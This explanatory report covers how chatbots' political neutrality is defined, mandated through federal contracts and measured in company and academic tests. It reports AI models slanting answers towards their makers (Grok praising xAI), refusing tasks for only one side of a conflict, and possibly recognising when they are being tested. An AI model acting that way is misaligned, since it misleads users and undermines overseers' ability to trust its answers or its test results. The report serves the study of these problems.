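| What the auditor does | Approval rate, labelled A | Approval rate, labelled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows everyone's group | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Mislabels a random fifth of each group | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
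| Recognises members of group B only in areas where they are the majority | 57% | 30% | 27 points |

Random mistakes mix the two groups, which makes their approval rates look more alike. The last row assumes that half of group B's applicants live in areas where their group is the majority, and 30% of them are approved, while the other half live elsewhere, and 50% of them are approved. The auditor counts the half living elsewhere as members of group A and compares everyone else with only the half approved at 30%, so the lenders' complaint would be justified in that case.

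Instead of assigning each person to one group, an auditor can use the probabilities as weights, so that someone with a 75% probability of belonging to group B counts as three-quarters of a member of group B and one-quarter of a member of group A. This can hide discrimination completely. Suppose every applicant has a 50% probability of belonging to each group, and the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Each applicant then counts equally towards both groups, so both estimated approval rates are 50% and the measured gap is zero. More generally, the method cannot detect that a lender treats two neighbours with the same surname differently because of their race.

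Auditors can check the estimates against a sample of people who have stated their race, such as mortgage applicants, though car buyers may differ from them. They can also report a range of possible gaps instead of one figure. Even the basic method is difficult in much of Europe, because countries such as France and Germany do not collect the census data on race that it requires. The EU's highest court has also held that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can count as sensitive data. A bank that guessed its customers' ethnicity from their surnames would therefore probably need the same legal justification as one that asked them.

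## Chatbots that are required or claimed to be politically neutral

Companies often claim that their chatbots are politically neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Companies have published tests of their own models, and outside researchers have run others. The results depend on what the testers compare and who grades the answers.

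### The order and the budget office's memo

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo to agencies, explains how to apply the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

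The memo covers every language model an agency buys, except for national security systems. Agencies must ask each vendor for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model card or a similar summary of the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more, especially if the public will use the chatbot. It can request the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the types of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include Colorado's and the EU's.

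Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to write these requirements into their purchasing policies. Their contracts should make compliance a condition of payment, so that an agency can cancel the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The second principle forbids only judgments that developers build in on purpose. A model that picked up a slant from its training data without anybody intending it would not break that rule, much as an unintended disparate impact is not disparate treatment. But a test of a chatbot's answers can reveal only the slant, not whether the developers intended it.

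### Writing the principles into contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, published a first draft of its terms in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeated both principles and gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its only example of an "ideological dogma". The government could test a system at any time with its own questions, which it did not have to disclose. If an agency cancelled a contract because the system violated the principles, the contractor would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system.

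GSA revised the draft in June after substantial pushback from industry, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that still objected. In August EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined three other advocacy groups in asking GSA to remove the principles. They argued that the draft used terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how a developer should meet or measure them. An administration that sets its own definition of neutrality, and tests for it with its own questions, could pressure developers to suit its politics.

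The Office of Management and Budget defends the policy only briefly, saying that it will ensure reliable answers, free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". Other arguments support it. Any buyer can set requirements for what it pays for, and an official who uses a chatbot to summarise thousands of public comments could pass on a slant without noticing. Keeping the test questions secret also makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. But GSA could keep them secret and still publish its definition of bias and a few examples.

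GSA's final terms took effect on October 19. They apply when the government buys a chatbot or similar product that handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, as has the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test for bias, for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses, and can suspend a model at any time. If it cancels a contract for cause, the contractor is now liable for removal costs only up to 25% of the order's value.

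This partly meets the coalition's objection. GSA's terms no longer require contractors to satisfy an undefined standard of ideological neutrality, but contractors may still have to pass undefined tests. The budget office's memo, which requires contracts to address both principles, also remains in force, so individual agencies may add their own terms.

### Is political neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no chatbot can avoid favouring some political views over others. Their first argument is that no position between left and right is neutral, because a moderate view is also a political position. If one person wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour and another wants none, a chatbot that recommends $10 disagrees with both. This is a good argument that recommendations cannot be neutral, but it is weaker when applied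 to descriptions. A chatbot could explain all three positions in terms their supporters would accept, though somebody would still have to decide which positions to include.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that doing nothing favours the stronger side. If a chatbot refuses to write campaign leaflets for anyone, a party with a hundred paid staff loses little, while a new party run by volunteers loses a lot. But this argument judges neutrality by its consequences, which they say elsewhere are too uncertain to evaluate. If they are right, nobody can be sure that inaction always helps the stronger side. The large party might have gained even more from a chatbot that wrote leaflets for everybody.

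Developers train chatbots on text by people with political views, then adjust them using ratings from other people with political views. This makes a slant likely, but a developer who measures the slant may be able to reduce it. Chatbots also answer partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer, which is a reason to judge a chatbot by many answers.

The argument refutes a claim to be neutral by every standard at once, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two chatbots, and neither does Rehak's conclusion that no data-based system is neutral. Fisher and colleagues accept this and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

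### Eight approximations

They propose eight ways to get closer to neutrality. The table applies each to the user question "Should the voting age be lowered to 16?"

| Approximation | What the user gets | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as the current voting age | Stating the current rule can look like approval of it |
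| Reasonable pluralism | The main arguments on each side | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | An opinion with a label describing its slant | A labelled opinion can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other user | Everyone may get the same slanted answer |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own politics | It reinforces what the user already believes |
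| System transparency | An opinion, from a chatbot whose developer publishes its general leanings | Knowing about a slant does not remove its influence |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of chatbots with different leanings | Most current models lean the same way |

Refusal is easy to understand, and it treats both sides alike as long as the chatbot also refuses to say whether the voting age should rise to 21. A chatbot that refuses one question and answers the other is biased even if each response looks harmless.

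Under reasonable pluralism, the answer might mention that many 16-year-olds work and pay tax, and that many have little experience of adult life. It would probably leave out the view that only property owners should vote. Few people today would object to that omission, though many eighteenth-century legislators would have.

A tester could check uniform neutrality by asking the chatbot the same question twice, saying first that the user lives in a conservative state and then that the user lives in a liberal one. A chatbot that argues for lowering the age in both cases is uniform but not pluralist. Fisher and colleagues also want chatbots to treat similar questions similarly, for example by expressing much the same sentiment when asked about Trump as when asked about Obama. A developer who calls a chatbot neutral therefore needs to say which approximation they mean.

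### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a test for political bias in November 2025, as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", Fortune (2025) reported. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a paired test, like those that changed the names on résumés. One prompt might ask for an argument for the Democrats' health care policies, and its partner for an argument for the Republicans'. The company used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories.

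A grader measured even-handedness, hedging and the share of requests the model refused. Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which both requests got similarly helpful answers, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Hedging is the share of answers that acknowledged the opposing view.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged the other side | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not stated | not stated |
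| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not stated | not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade some of the pairs, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Agreement shows that the graders are consistent, but both models could miss the same problems. The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

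Claude also ran with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The test covered mainly American politics, and each conversation had only one request and one answer.

Anthropic's main standard is symmetry between two answers. A chatbot could meet it by writing two equally weak essays, or by enthusiastically agreeing with whoever is asking. The hedging score is harder to interpret, because an overall figure of 40% could mean that the model hedged 40% of its answers to each side, or 80% to one side and none to the other.

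### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a test that scores each answer separately. The test has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The strongly conservative version begins by claiming that the country is "being invaded", and the strongly liberal one calls border policy racist.

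The grader, OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model, looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for only one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI's standard for neutrality comes from its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Staff wrote sample answers to illustrate the standard and used them to check the grader. Bias scores run from 0 (best) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the sample answers scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused little bias. Emotionally charged questions caused more, and strongly liberal ones had a larger effect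 than strongly conservative ones.

OpenAI also applied the grader to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so this figure understates the rate of bias among political responses. If 1% of responses concerned politics, the same estimate would mean that fewer than 1% of those showed signs of bias.

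Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests can give the same chatbot different results. A chatbot that encourages every user's political views, left or right, could do well on Anthropic's even-handedness score, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down for amplifying the user's slant. Each company set its own standard and used its own model as the grader.

### How much the grader matters

In 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia tended to favour those from socially liberal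 parties.

Ratings varied much more between graders than between encyclopedias. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, and Claude only 25%. Yet all four graders, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The graders' instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's own policy does, which might have favoured Wikipedia. But when Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

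### Asking people on both sides

Another approach, from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), defines a neutral answer as one that people on opposite sides of an issue approve of as much as possible and about equally. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval on each side. The first step is to discard any answer if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. The second is to choose, from the remaining answers, the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as neutral.

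They recruited 7,434 Americans online and chose 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The questions came from real posts on Reddit, some calm and some angry. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote a conservative answer, a liberal answer and a balanced one, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Ratings in the table run from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

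| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

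The usual answers from four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, which gives the administration's concern some support. Grok's pleased both sides almost equally on average, but both sides preferred the balanced answers. Grok leaned left on some issues, such as abortion, and right on others, such as deportation.

The balanced answer was the most neutral, by the researchers' definition, on 12 of the 20 issues. The same model had the widest gap when answering in its usual way, so a simple instruction nearly closed the gap. That counts against the idea that slanted training data make slanted answers unavoidable.

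Balanced answers usually lost only a little approval. Each side rated them 0.06 points lower than answers that simply agreed with that side. The drop was much larger on some issues, and on abortion conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Some people objected to any mention of the other side, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

An approval of 0.68 is also closer to mild agreement than to enthusiasm, and approval doesn't show that an answer is accurate. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

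### Changing the language or the country

Most of these tests use English and American politics. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten that were supposed to be neutral. Software then placed the neutral passages on a line between the other two sets. If a model's neutral text on immigration falls nearer the "for" end in Thai than in English, people reading in Thai get a different idea of what is neutral than people reading in English.

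Language and its interaction with the topic explained 62% of the variation that the researchers could trace to language, topic or model. The model explained only 12%, so switching from one company's chatbot to another would not solve the problem. The languages had no fixed lean either, because the same language could shift the text one way on democracy and the other way on gender.

However, all of this traceable variation made up only 12% of the total. The other 88% was among passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, mostly because the requests were worded differently. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to a chatbot's politics in any language. The study used only one translation of each prompt, so some of the effect may come from the translator's choice of words.

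International politics causes similar problems. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) described imaginary violations of international law and swapped the aggressor and the victim. A pair might differ only in whether Russia attacks Ukraine or Ukraine attacks Russia. They ran 5,600 pairs using seven models that anyone can download, and another model scored the differences on a scale from 0 to 15.

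Long answers always differ a little, so the researchers also ran the test with countries that have no recent conflict and with invented countries such as Estrygon and Barataria. All seven models were 0.50 to 2.11 points less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about these controls. For some models, much of the difference arose because they refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries.

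### Stories about the chatbot's maker

A chatbot could treat every party and country alike and still favour the company that built it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 kinds of question. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story, without being told which company's model had written it.

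A simple average would be misleading, because some companies' scandals are worse than others and some models are kinder to everybody. Suppose answers can score from 0 to 1. Other companies' models average 0.40 on stories about company X and 0.50 on the rest, so X's stories seem to be more damaging. X's own models average 0.55 on stories about X and 0.50 on the rest. The bias towards the maker is the difference between those two gaps:

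(0.55 − 0.50) − (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.15

The researchers found almost exactly that for xAI, at 0.148, compared with 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. They found no such bias for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effects for Anthropic and OpenAI are small enough that a user would be unlikely to notice them in one conversation. In one of the clearest examples, the researchers gave Grok a blog post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza, and asked whether to change their dealings with xAI. Grok advised no changes and praised the company's transparency.

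The study does not show why this happens. A company may train its model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training it on employees' writing. Finke and Casper point out that Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude call for caution about actions that would harm the company's reputation. They also consider that a model may develop the tendency by itself. The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least bias, which may be progress or may mean that newer models are better at recognising a test.

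The companies' political tests would miss this bias because they vary the user's politics but not the company under discussion. GSA's March draft came closer to addressing it because it would have let the government ask contractors to document known commercial biases as well as political ones.

### When balance and accuracy conflict

The scientific evidence that human activity is the main cause of climate change is overwhelming, but Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to agree. A chatbot that gives a paragraph to each view treats the parties equally but misleads the user about the evidence. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism", and it is also known as false balance. A chatbot that says human activity is the main cause is accurate, but some users will think it has taken a side.

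The federal order's two principles can conflict here, and so can the companies' standards. Anthropic's grader checks for similarly strong evidence in both answers, which an honest model cannot provide when asked to argue both that humans are warming the planet and that they are not. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but none of the three scores measures it. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, so a model can answer plainly where they do not, provided the grader correctly judges which viewpoints are legitimate.

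Amayuelas and colleagues used a version of Anthropic's method and found that gender, immigration and climate change had the most uneven pairs in all 11 models, usually because the model gave more help to the side in favour. Factual accuracy may not fully explain the climate result, because the prompts asked mainly about support for environmental policies, on which reasonable people can disagree regardless of the scientific evidence. The prompts also make the result hard to interpret. For example, one template produces a request to write a report "opposing climate change", which could mean arguing for efforts to stop it.

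A better approach is to separate the factual question from the political one. A chatbot can state that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and be open about what remains uncertain, such as how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. If the user asks whether the government should tax carbon, it can give the best arguments on each side, because the answer depends partly on how people weigh costs today against harm later. Stray and colleagues' test of approval suits the political question, but on the factual one, a majority on either side could disapprove of a true answer. Stray and colleagues suggest that the need to satisfy opponents would discourage false claims, but they have not tested this on factual disputes.

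The separation is harder to maintain when the user has asked about something else. Suppose a federal employee asks a chatbot to summarise a forecast of flood damage, and the summary mentions that emissions from human activity are making heavy rain more common. Officials might disagree about whether that sentence is relevant science or "unsolicited ideological content". GSA's final terms let the government test for such content, but published accounts of them include no definition that would settle the disagreement.
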